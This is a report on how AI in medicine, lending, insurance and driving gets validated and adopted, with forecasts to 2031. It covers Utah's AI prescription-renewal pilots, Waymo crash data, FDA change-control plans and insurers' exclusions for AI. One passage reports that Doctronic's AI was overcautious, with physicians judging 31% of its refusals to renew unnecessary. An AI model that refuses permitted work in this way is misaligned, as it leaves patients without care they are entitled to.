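Proof is slow partly because testers have to wait for outcomes. They can't check a five-year prediction of kidney disease until five years have passed. They also have to gather cases and analyse the results, and some then wait for an official review.

### Where the months go

Suppose a lender wants to test a new model on 20,000 loans by seeing which borrowers default within two years. At 5,000 loans a month, it needs four months to make the loans and another two years to see which default. Suppose also that a breast-screening programme wants to test software that reads mammograms, and needs 500 cancers for a reliable result. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, it must screen 100,000 women, which takes six months at 200,000 a year. It then has to wait two years for any missed cancers to appear.

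The table adds rough guesses for analysis and review, and assumes that AI can shorten both a great deal.

| Months spent on | Loan model | Loan model, with AI's help | Screening software | Screening software, with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering cases | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Waiting for the last outcome | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Analysis | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Official review | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
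| Total | 33 | 29.5 | 38 | 32.5 |

AI saves 11% of the time in the first case and 14% in the second. Even if analysis and review took no time, the tests would last 28 and 30 months. Adding clinics or lenders would shorten only the time needed to gather cases.

The Swedish MASAI trial had a similar timetable. It enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022 and followed them for two years. Its results on cancers diagnosed between screenings came out in January 2026. Faster analysis and publication could have saved at most the 13 months after follow-up ended.

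Testing a program on old records avoids gathering new data and waiting for outcomes. But stored mammograms can't show how radiologists will respond to the program's marks, and a lender's repayment records leave out the applicants it refused. The lender can get the missing evidence by approving a random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it approves 500 and 100 default. If it earns $100 on each good loan and loses $1,000 on each bad one, the experiment costs 100 × $1,000 − 400 × $100 = $60,000. The lender still has to wait two years for the results.

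The wait gets shorter only if the tester uses an earlier event as the outcome. If the lender looked at missed payments in the first six months, its test would take 11.5 months instead of 29.5. But the lender would learn little about borrowers who lose their jobs in the second year.

### Utah's staged permission

A regulator can also let people use a system while the evidence is still coming in. A Utah programme suspends particular rules so that companies can try out AI services. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has processed renewals of about 190 common medicines there, for $4 each. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how physicians' control loosens in three phases. A second company, Legion, has a similar agreement for psychiatric medicines. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026)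 reports that a third, Nolla Health, began offering first prescriptions for acne in October.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing common medicines | Renewing psychiatric medicines | Starting and renewing acne treatments applied to the skin |
| Physician approves each prescription first | 250 patients | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
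| Physician checks a sample | 5–10% a month | Monthly | Weekly |

The only detailed results so far are Doctronic's, and they come from the company's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewing them agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician then reviewed the disputed ones. The 97% figure the company publicises is the share of cases in which at least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal.

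That way of counting favors the AI, because only the disputed recommendations got a second opinion. If a second physician had also examined the accepted ones and objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have accepted only about 83% of all recommendations (0.91 × 0.91). The AI was also cautious, and physicians thought 31% of its refusals to renew were unnecessary.

A more basic weakness is that the physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. The AI asks patients whether they have had these tests, but Jaiswal and colleagues, in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), found nothing in the public documents to show that it can see the results. If a patient's last test was abnormal and neither the AI nor the physician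 knows, they will agree and both be wrong. The American College of Physicians raised a related concern in a letter to the state's medical board, noting that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition (ACP).

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). About three months after the launch, the state's AI office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

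The pilot launched quickly but has been slow to gather the cases needed for proof, although arguments about delay usually focus on official review. Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025 and had patients within about three months, but it was still in the first phase after seven months. According to Nonalgorithmic, Utah residents made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The rest presumably include people who failed the identity check, gave up or went on to a physician. At fewer than 67 completed renewals a month, 1,250 would take at least 19 months, and the agreement lasts only 12 unless the state extends it. Nonalgorithmic also reports that the first phase covers 250 requests in each group of medicines, which would take longer still.

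Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure but sets no pass marks. Legion's requires its AI to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 97% would not have met either mark. The first test is fairly easy to pass by luck. It allows four disagreements, so an AI whose true agreement rate is 97% would pass about 13% of the time. The second test is much stricter. It allows nine disagreements, so an AI with a true rate of 98% has less than a 1% chance of passing, and even one with a true rate of 99% would fail more often than not.

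Passing both tests would still reveal little about rare disasters. By the rule of three, 1,250 renewals without a serious injury are compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 400.

Utah has corrected some early faults. Law professor Michelle Mello criticized the state for having no plan for an independent evaluation, and Doctronic for disclaiming liability for harm in its terms (Stanford FSI, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing Doctronic's cases, and the state announced outside evaluators along with its new pilots in October (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit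 its liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

Acne may also be a better subject for this kind of test because patients can usually see within two or three months whether a treatment is working. Nolla could therefore measure results as well as physicians' agreement. Its 96% agreement figure predates the pilot. Other states can't assume they could do the same, because a state can waive only its own rules. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but it could still do so.

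### Supervised testing in Britain

British regulators have kept their rules in force and offered companies help with testing. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs a scheme called AI Live Testing, in which firms try AI on real customers with advice from the regulator's staff and a technical partner. The first group joined in late 2025 and included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, started a similar scheme for medical software, called the AI Airlock, with a pilot on five products, including a Philips program that summarises radiology reports. Companies in the Airlock work out with the regulator what evidence a new kind of product needs, but taking part does not give them permission to sell it.

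Live testing can quickly show whether customers misunderstand a chatbot or staff ignore a warning, but it can't show any sooner whether borrowers will repay. The schemes probably help more by showing other companies what to prove. Published guidelines did this for the device reviews Stern studied, and the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) now gives firms examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from live testing. Neither scheme has yet measured time saved, and a few volunteers, probably among the best-prepared firms, would be a poor sample.

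### Waymo's 270 million miles

A product in wide use can generate evidence far faster than any trial. The driverless taxi company Waymo compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, in an analysis that *Fortune* reported in November 2026. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

Over this many miles, the difference is unlikely to be luck. If human drivers in the same places had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over the same distance. An 82% reduction leaves about 194, and chance would typically move that figure by only about 14. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how well it matched the human drivers to its own routes and conditions. But an error in the matching would have to be very large to explain the whole difference.

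The same miles are much weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would average about 3.4 over 270 million miles. A fleet twice as safe would average 1.7, but would still have a 24% chance of three or more.

An average can also hide a failure in unusual conditions. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The incident is consistent with the 82% because closed freeways are such a tiny part of the 270 million miles that the cars could handle them badly without much effect on the total.

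California could respond within days because anyone can see a car in the wrong place, and it could leave the city service running. Bad loan decisions and missed cancers are much harder to spot. Waymo's crashes could also be compared with those of human drivers, which police and insurers already record. Few hospitals keep a comparable record of their doctors' wrong diagnoses. Medicine and lending could collect this much evidence from use only if somebody paid to track the outcomes, as lenders already do for the loans they make.

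### AI reviewers and machine-checked proofs

AI can do much of the paperwork of validation, such as matching test results to legal duties and finding gaps in the evidence. *From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten experts and a survey of 15 practitioners about AI tools for complying with the EU's AI Act. Participants thought the tools were promising for organising evidence but had strong concerns about full automation. The sample was small, and the study measured opinions rather than time saved.

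An AI reviewer could also find faults in a test before anyone has collected new outcomes. If a human or AI reviewer had checked how Epic dated the onset of sepsis, they might have found the flaw before hundreds of hospitals adopted its first sepsis model.

Using one AI to check another's decisions is riskier because the second can repeat many of the first's errors. Doctronic's proposal includes having a language model review every conversation. Suppose the prescribing AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewing AI misses a tenth of those errors, which leaves undetected errors in 0.2% of cases. If half the errors occur because neither program has access to the patient's blood tests, the reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so the remaining rate is 1% + 0.1% = 1.1%.

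Machine-checked proof offers much greater certainty about a narrower question. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. A separate program can check every step of such a proof. One result covers test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips. It shows that the test programs that run a single sequence of instructions cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such work used to take years. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

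Proof could remove some of the work of assurance. It covers all inputs instead of a sample, so the rule of three doesn't apply. A company could prove that an insulin calculator never recommends more than the limit a clinician has set, or that a credit model never gives a better score to an applicant because she has more debt. A regulator could then check the proof in minutes instead of sampling thousands of cases.

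The proof shows that the program does what its specification describes. Whether a borrower will repay depends on her job, her health and the economy, and none of these is in the code. To prove that a credit model is right, one would have to include an assumption about future borrowers in the specification, and that assumption can only be tested against what real borrowers do. Epic's first sepsis model missed two thirds of the cases, and proving its code correct would not have changed that.

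### Is faster proof weaker?

Since 1992 the US drug regulator, the FDA, has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases on early signs that they work, such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company confirms the benefit later. In 2024 Ian Liu and colleagues followed up 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received such approval from 2013 to 2017. More than five years later, a further trial had shown that patients lived longer or better for 20 of them (43%). Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still waiting for a decision. Patients got the 20 useful treatments earlier, but many others took drugs that had side effects and no demonstrated benefit.

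Tests have fared worse. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without authorisation if they had validated the tests themselves. Many of the tests were inaccurate. The agency tightened the policy within two months and later removed more than 200 tests from its list. Two FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, wrote in 2021 that the original policy had been flawed.

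The same pandemic also produced proof that was both fast and strong. The British RECOVERY trial began enrolling hospital patients in March 2020, and in June it showed that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduces deaths. It compared 2,104 patients randomly assigned to receive the drug with 4,321 assigned to go without it. The trial was fast because more than 170 hospitals took part, the forms were short, and the researchers counted deaths within 28 days.

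Faster testing therefore gives weaker proof when it saves time by measuring a less important outcome or trusting the seller's own tests. Enrolling patients at more hospitals saves time without weakening the proof. Many medical and credit models would save less time from wider enrollment than the RECOVERY trial did, because their outcomes take years to appear. Staged permission can give proof as strong as an ordinary trial's if the regulator collects outcomes and is willing to stop the rollout, but under accelerated approval the confirming evidence has often been late and sometimes disappointing.

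### When the model changes before the test ends

If a vendor replaces its model every six months, it will release four newer versions before the shortened loan test in the table ends. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its screening program, and the maker was selling version 2 before the trial's final results were published. A hospital can't be certain that those results apply to the version it would buy.

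A hospital can compare the old and new versions of an AI system directly. Suppose it runs both on 20,000 stored scans with known outcomes, and they give different answers on 400. Only those 400 matter, since the two versions are equally right or wrong on all the others. If the new version is right on 250 of them and the old one on 150, the new version's accuracy is half a percentage point higher, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. The comparison takes days instead of years. But it assumes that doctors will respond to the new version as they did to the old one, so a version that displays its results differently may need a new trial.

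The FDA now lets companies use this kind of comparison to avoid repeated reviews. Under a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022, a company's first application describes its planned updates, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release those updates without a new application. A maker of eye-screening software might promise to support new cameras only if each update still detects 87% of diseased eyes on a fresh set of photographs. If each review takes five months, four such updates save 20 months of review, though the company still has to do the tests. A company can't use the plan to turn a program for diabetic eye disease into one for glaucoma.

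The pass mark has to be sound from the start, because the FDA doesn't review each update's results before release. This is harder when AI is cheap to develop, because companies can test many versions. If a version that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a company tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Companies therefore need new test cases or a limit on the number of attempts.

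Frequent replacement makes a full trial of every version impossible, but many institutions replace their models less often. The Michigan study of Epic's first sepsis model was still relevant years later, because many hospitals had kept the model. Late evidence is least useful for chatbots that a vendor updates on its own servers, because the customer may be unable to keep the version that passed.

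Doctronic's pilot already has a version of this problem. After the early results, one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Under the agreement, the software is expected to improve as results come in, but there is no rule for restarting the count of patients when it changes. If the company makes the AI less cautious after the first phase, the version that later renews prescriptions without physicians will not be the one whose decisions they approved.

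## Where capable AI will and will not be deployed

In 2026 a doctor can ask a language model about a patient's rash without anyone's permission, but a bank that let the same model refuse a loan would owe the applicant specific reasons. Forecasts for the two uses should therefore differ. The forecasts below start from how long earlier tools took to spread, then adjust for what seems to have helped or hindered them. Probabilities are this reference's own inferences unless attributed to a named source.

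### How long earlier tools took

Permission in this table means a regulator's authorisation or, for mortgage scores, the consent of the companies that buy the loans.

| Tool | Credible demonstration | Years to permission | Years to use in half of eligible cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole risk scores | 1928 | None needed | Unknown; more than half of states had such tools by 2004 |
| Consumer credit scorecards | 1958 | None needed | More than 21 |
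| Leeds program for abdominal pain | 1971 | None needed | Never |
| MYCIN | 1979 | None needed | Never |
| Credit-based insurance scores | Unknown | Varied by state | Unknown; all major car insurers used them by 2007 |
| Mortgage underwriting programs | 1994 | About 1 | Unknown; about two thirds of new mortgages by 2023 |
| Mammogram-marking software | By 1998 | Unknown | About 7 after approval |
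| Wildfire models in California | By 2005 | At least 20 | Unknown; allowed only since 2025 |
| Autonomous eye test | 2017 | About 1 | Not reached; below 1% after five years |
| VantageScore 4.0 | 2022 | About 4 | Not reached; just over 20% in October 2026 |

Only the mammography software has a date for reaching half of cases. That date, 2005, is estimated by drawing a straight line between the software's shares of Medicare's screening mammograms in 2004 and 2008.

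The end of 2031 is five years away, so the most useful base rate is how often a tool reached half of eligible cases within five years of being allowed. Eight of the ten tools have been allowed for that long. Six of them clearly did not reach half, and the records for the other two, mortgage programs and insurance scores, don't show whether they did. That gives between zero and two successes in eight. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a short record. Applied here, it gives a starting estimate of 10–30% for the chance that a tool institutions are allowed to use today will handle half its eligible cases by the end of 2031.

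The ten tools in the table are a very small sample and not a random one. Historians write about tools that succeeded or failed in an interesting way, so the table omits uninteresting failures. It also omits Epic's first sepsis model, which has no starting date because it spread to hundreds of hospitals without a credible demonstration. The table may therefore make institutions look more careful and slower than they are.

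### Six features that went with use

AI tools are easier to adopt when outcomes are known quickly, because users soon learn whether to trust them. Visible and reversible errors help for a similar reason. Richwine and colleagues note that the fastest-growing hospital uses of predictive AI in 2024 were administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing, where mistakes tend to be noticed and staff can usually correct them. A tool is also easier to introduce when someone can sign off on it, and a tool exempt from approval can be deployed without waiting for it. Of the six factors, payment has the best evidence, which comes from mammography software and electronic records.

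The evidence on settled liability is weaker, mostly because settled liability is rare. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. Human sign-off therefore protected the company by leaving the risk with the doctor. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians who harm a patient while using an AI product as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and hospitals or vendors to be held responsible for errors by AI that they require doctors to use.

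The next table gives each use one point for each feature it has, half a point for each it partly has and none for any it lacks.

| Use | Short lag | Visible, reversible errors | Sign-off | No outside approval | Payer | Settled liability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting clinical notes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 5½ |
| Settling car and home claims | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 5½ |
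| Diagnostic advice to doctors | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 4 |
| Insurance rating by machine learning | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 4 |
| Credit decisions by language models | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 2½ |
| Bail and parole advice by language models | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 2½ |
| Renewing prescriptions autonomously | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 2 |
| Diagnosing patients without a doctor | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
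| Reading mammograms without a radiologist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This score uses Burgess's parole method with equal weights, and it has the same flaw as his first results, because the features come from the histories they are supposed to explain. It also gets one important comparison wrong. The Leeds program would score about 4 and mammography software 2½, yet hospitals ignored the Leeds program while mammography software became almost universal. The score leaves out whether the data are already in the computer, and the Leeds program's users had to enter the data themselves. This omission matters less now because most of the nine uses have electronic data. The score also ignores how much better a new tool is than the old one, which matters a great deal for pricing, lending and bail.

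### Nine forecasts

| Use | Question | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | Does AI draft the notes for at least half of visits to American doctors? | 35% | 80% |
| Diagnostic advice | Do at least half of American doctors in a national survey use AI to help with diagnosis? | 35% | 70% |
| Claims | Does one of the ten largest American car or home insurers report settling half its claims without an employee deciding? | 20% | 55% |
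| Insurance rating | Do filed machine-learning models, rather than multipliers, set prices for half of American car insurance by premium? | 8% | 25% |
| Credit | Do language models make the final decision on a tenth of American consumer credit applications? | 2% | 10% |
| Bail and parole | Does any American state use a language model's advice in most of its bail or parole decisions? | 2% | 8% |
| Prescriptions | Does AI renew a million American prescriptions in a year without a doctor approving each one? | 12% | 45% |
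| Diagnosing patients | Can a company legally sell software across the United States in which a language model diagnoses patients with no doctor involved? | 25% | 60% |
| Mammograms | Does software alone report at least half the mammograms in any country's national screening programme? | 4% | 20% |

The thresholds differ, so a higher number doesn't always mean wider use. A million renewals would be a tiny fraction of the billions of prescriptions American pharmacies fill each year, and the question about diagnosing patients is only about permission. If a question can't be answered from a survey or official report, it should count as a "no".

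### Notes, advice and claims

The forecast for note-taking software is far above the base rate because the software has nearly all the features that helped earlier tools. *Beyond human ears* reports one study of 45 clinicians in which it saved a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day saves 52 minutes and notices the benefit on the first day.

Counts of users overstate how widely AI scribes have spread. *Beyond human ears* cites a health system in which over 7,000 doctors used AI for more than 2.5 million patient encounters in 14 months. That is about 26 encounters per doctor per month, under a tenth of the 300 for a doctor who sees 15 patients on each of 20 working days. Many of the doctors presumably started partway through, which would lower the average. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* notes that some benefits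 grow with the share of visits in which doctors use the software, and that studies define adoption differently.

Doctors have been more optimistic. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in January and February, found that 28% used AI to document visits or billing, up from 21% in 2024. Among those who thought this use relevant to their practice, 61% were already using it or expected to start by the end of 2026. That figure leaves out doctors who didn't think it relevant, who are less likely to adopt it, and some who expect to start may have trouble fitting it into their clinics. If a national study found that AI was used in fewer than a fifth of visits in 2028, the 2031 forecast would fall to about half.

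The future use of AI to help with diagnosis depends on whether adoption continues at its current pace or speeds up to match that of research summaries. The same survey found that the share of doctors using AI to help with diagnosis rose from 12% to 17% in two years, while the share using it to summarise research and standards of care rose from 13% to 39%. The odds of use grew by a factor of 1.5 for diagnosis and 4.3 for summaries. If the odds for diagnosis keep growing at the same rate, the share will reach 24% in early 2028 and 32% in early 2030. At the rate for summaries, it would reach 47% and 79% by those dates.

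The faster path has become more likely since the survey. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, in which more than half of physicians said they used AI daily. Many had moved from using it for paperwork to using it for clinical questions, though mostly to search the literature. A doctor who asks a chatbot what could cause a set of symptoms may call that research or diagnosis, so the answer could depend on the survey's wording. A widely reported malpractice verdict against a doctor who had followed a chatbot's advice would lower the forecast, and the legal protection that the association wants would raise it.

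Claims handling scores as well as notes do, but its threshold requires the insurer to let the AI decide. The risk is small for a claim such as a dented door, because the customer sees the offer at once and can dispute it. Staff will keep handling large and contested claims for longer, but these are a minority of claims by number. The forecast covers only car and home insurance. In health insurance, laws like California's already allow only clinicians to refuse claims on medical grounds. If a state extended such a rule to other claims, insurers could still pay claims automatically and send only refusals to staff, so the forecast would fall only a little.

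### Pricing, lending and bail

Insurers have the data and the money to build complex models, and they can check their predictions fairly quickly because most car claims arrive within a year. But they have less reason to file a complex model with regulators when they can file what machine learning finds as ordinary multipliers. Half of premiums is therefore a demanding threshold. The 2031 forecast would rise to about 40% if California, which requires prior approval, accepted a car-insurance model made of thousands of decision trees, because national companies could then use one model nearly everywhere.

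Banks could use a language model in lending without letting it decide on any loans. The model can read an applicant's payslips and bank statements and pass the figures to a scorecard, and an employee can check its work. Letting it make the final decision would benefit the bank much less, because even a very intelligent model can't tell from an application what will later happen to the borrower, and the bank would still have to explain each refusal. This forecast would change more if a language model clearly beat a modern credit model in a large test on the same applicants than if supervisors issued new guidance.

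The forecast for bail and parole is 8%, much lower than their weak proof requirements alone would suggest, because states are not looking for more sophisticated risk scores. Bail reformers have lost interest in risk tools, judges often override them, and a short checklist already does about as well as complex models. A randomised trial in which judges with AI advice jailed fewer people without an increase in crime would raise the forecast to perhaps 20%. The chance that by the end of 2031 a state will let software order someone's detention without a judge or other official is below 1%.

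### Decisions without a professional

Utah's AI completed fewer than 600 prescription renewals in nine months, or about 800 a year. Reaching a million a year would require 1,250 times as many, which one national pharmacy chain or telehealth company could supply if enough states agreed. State permission is the main obstacle before 2028. After that, the main obstacle will probably be liability, because someone else has to pay for mistakes when no doctor signs the renewal. Independent results showing that the AI catches overdue or abnormal blood tests would raise the 2031 forecast to about 60%.

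Companies that want to sell diagnosis directly to patients are waiting for the FDA to explain what evidence it expects. According to Bettelheim, the agency is weighing whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants it to keep using its current approaches for generative AI. Either choice could lead to an authorised product by 2031. Sales are less certain, because patients already put the same questions to general chatbots. Final guidance with a stated accuracy standard would raise the 2028 forecast to about 40%.

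The forecast for mammograms is low mainly because of timing. The Swedish MASAI trial took 57 months from its first patient to its results on cancers that appeared between screenings. A trial of software working alone that began in January 2027 and kept to the same schedule would report in October 2031. A national programme would therefore have to act on earlier evidence, as Denmark's Capital Region did when it was short of radiologists. Tests on old images are more informative for software working alone than for software that only advises, because they could show how often it misses a visible cancer and the result would not depend on how a radiologist reacts. If a large trial already under way published good results for software alone, the 2031 forecast would rise to about 35%. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists is a reason not to raise it further because of accuracy alone.

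### When insurers exclude AI

Liability insurance determines who can afford to pay for an AI system's mistakes. Until recently, most policies covered losses from AI because they did not mention it, which lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies were covering data breaches they had never priced. Insurers responded by excluding cyber losses from those policies and selling cyber insurance separately.

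In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
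- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that deals with products and completed work.

The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions, professional errors and fiduciary duties. It applies to almost any use or development of AI.

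Insurers worry more about many losses at once than about the average loss. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, and if the clinics' errors are unrelated, it will see more than 20 less than once in 500 years. If all the clinics use the same program and it fails for all of them at once, the average is still ten claims a year, but one year in 100 brings 1,000 claims costing $1 billion. The insurer needs far more capital in the second case, and with little loss history it can't tell which case it faces.

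That history is still limited. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, on "very limited claim activity to date". A colleague of his argued that AI is often one step in an ordinary accident and that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes. The argument is a good one, although brokers have reason to dislike gaps in the policies they sell. If a nurse misreads a chart that AI summarised, a court may have to decide whether the resulting injury arose out of AI.

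The number of insurers using the exclusions is unknown. A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal expects insurers to adopt some version quickly in most lines of insurance, but says competition could hold them back and some may prefer to charge for the risk. There is about a 40% chance that at least half of American general liability policies will exclude generative AI by the end of 2028, and about a 55% chance by the end of 2031. Both estimates would change after a first large claim or if a court interpreted the exclusions broadly.

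The direct effect on the nine uses should be modest. The standard forms apply to generative AI, so they probably don't affect conventional scorecards. They also apply to general liability policies rather than malpractice policies, which pay for most mistakes by doctors. Malpractice insurers matter more for autonomous care. If the largest of them refused to cover prescriptions that no doctor had approved, the 2031 forecast for renewals would drop from 45% to about 25%.

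No evidence will satisfy an exclusion, just as none would satisfy California's old ban on wildfire models, so an exclusion is not an assurance requirement. An insurer that offered cover to companies with good test results would create a requirement, and probably a useful one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that weak outside scrutiny of leading AI companies "inhibits confident deployment of AI in high-stakes contexts". It urges governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions quickly, and to require their own suppliers to have explicit cover for AI risks. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI. The argument matches the trust view, for which there is still little evidence of increased adoption. In the medical association's survey, 88% of doctors said validation of safety and efficacy was important for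 adoption, but hospitals have adopted tools without it.

### Rapid progress, deregulation or disaster

The nine forecasts average over very different futures, so the next table gives the probabilities for the end of 2031 if one of three things happens before the end of 2028. Very rapid progress means AI that can automate all white-collar work. Broad deregulation means that the United States and the EU drop most requirements for approval before use in these fields. A serious public failure means deaths or heavy losses that investigators trace to an AI system doing the job in that row.

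| Use | Forecast for 2031 | Very rapid progress | Broad deregulation | Serious public failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 80% | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Diagnostic advice | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Claims | 55% | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| Insurance rating | 25% | 35% | 40% | 20% |
| Credit | 10% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Bail and parole | 8% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| Prescriptions | 45% | 65% | 70% | 25% |
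| Diagnosing patients | 60% | 75% | 85% | 40% |
| Mammograms | 20% | 30% | 25% | 10% |

Very rapid progress is a serious possibility. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. All of them expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their main new evidence is an estimate by the AI evaluator METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

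A surprise that large is a reason to take fast progress seriously and to distrust precise dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their group's AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The forecasts in the table assume a 40% chance of very rapid progress before the end of 2028, which is more cautious than the group's own numbers. For prescriptions, the forecast is 65% with such progress and about 32% without it, or about 45% overall (0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 32).

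Even AI of that kind would change little by the end of 2028 where proof depends on outcomes. If it arrived at the end of 2027 and designed a perfect credit model on its first day, the two-year loan test described earlier would still take 28 months, even with instant analysis and review, so the results would come in spring 2030. Lenders could act sooner only by relying on old records.

Deregulation matters most where a rule forbids something that customers already want, as with prescriptions and diagnosis. It would do little for AI in bail decisions, which needs hardly any approval now. It would also leave liability in place, and could make insurers more wary because no regulator would have checked the product.

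A public failure would probably do less lasting damage than people expect at the time. Many hospitals kept Epic's first sepsis model after the Michigan study, and Waymo kept its city service after the freeway ban. Failures with visible victims and nobody to share the blame would do the most damage, which is why the table shows the sharpest drops for autonomous prescribing and diagnosis.

### Does general AI break the pattern?

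Each of the ten tools in the base-rate table did one job. A hospital that bought the eye test got a camera and a program for one disease, and had to start again for the next. A language model can draft a note, check a guideline and write to an insurer after a single installation, so a hospital can reorganise its work once for many uses. On this argument, the history of narrow tools is weak evidence about how widely language models will be adopted.

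The objection is largely right for tools that need no approval. The share of doctors using AI to summarise research tripled in two years, and the average number of uses of AI per doctor in the American Medical Association's surveys rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026. Consumer credit scoring, by contrast, took more than two decades to reach about a fifth of decisions. This faster adoption is why the forecasts for notes and diagnostic advice are well above 10–30%.

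A model's generality helps much less when someone must prove that it can act alone. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a model makes a particular grave mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 cases requires 3,000 test cases with no such mistake. A model with 20 medical uses needs 60,000 cases, unless success at one task is good evidence about another. It sometimes is, but a model that reads blood tests well could still miss drug interactions, and regulators have no agreed way to give credit for general capability.

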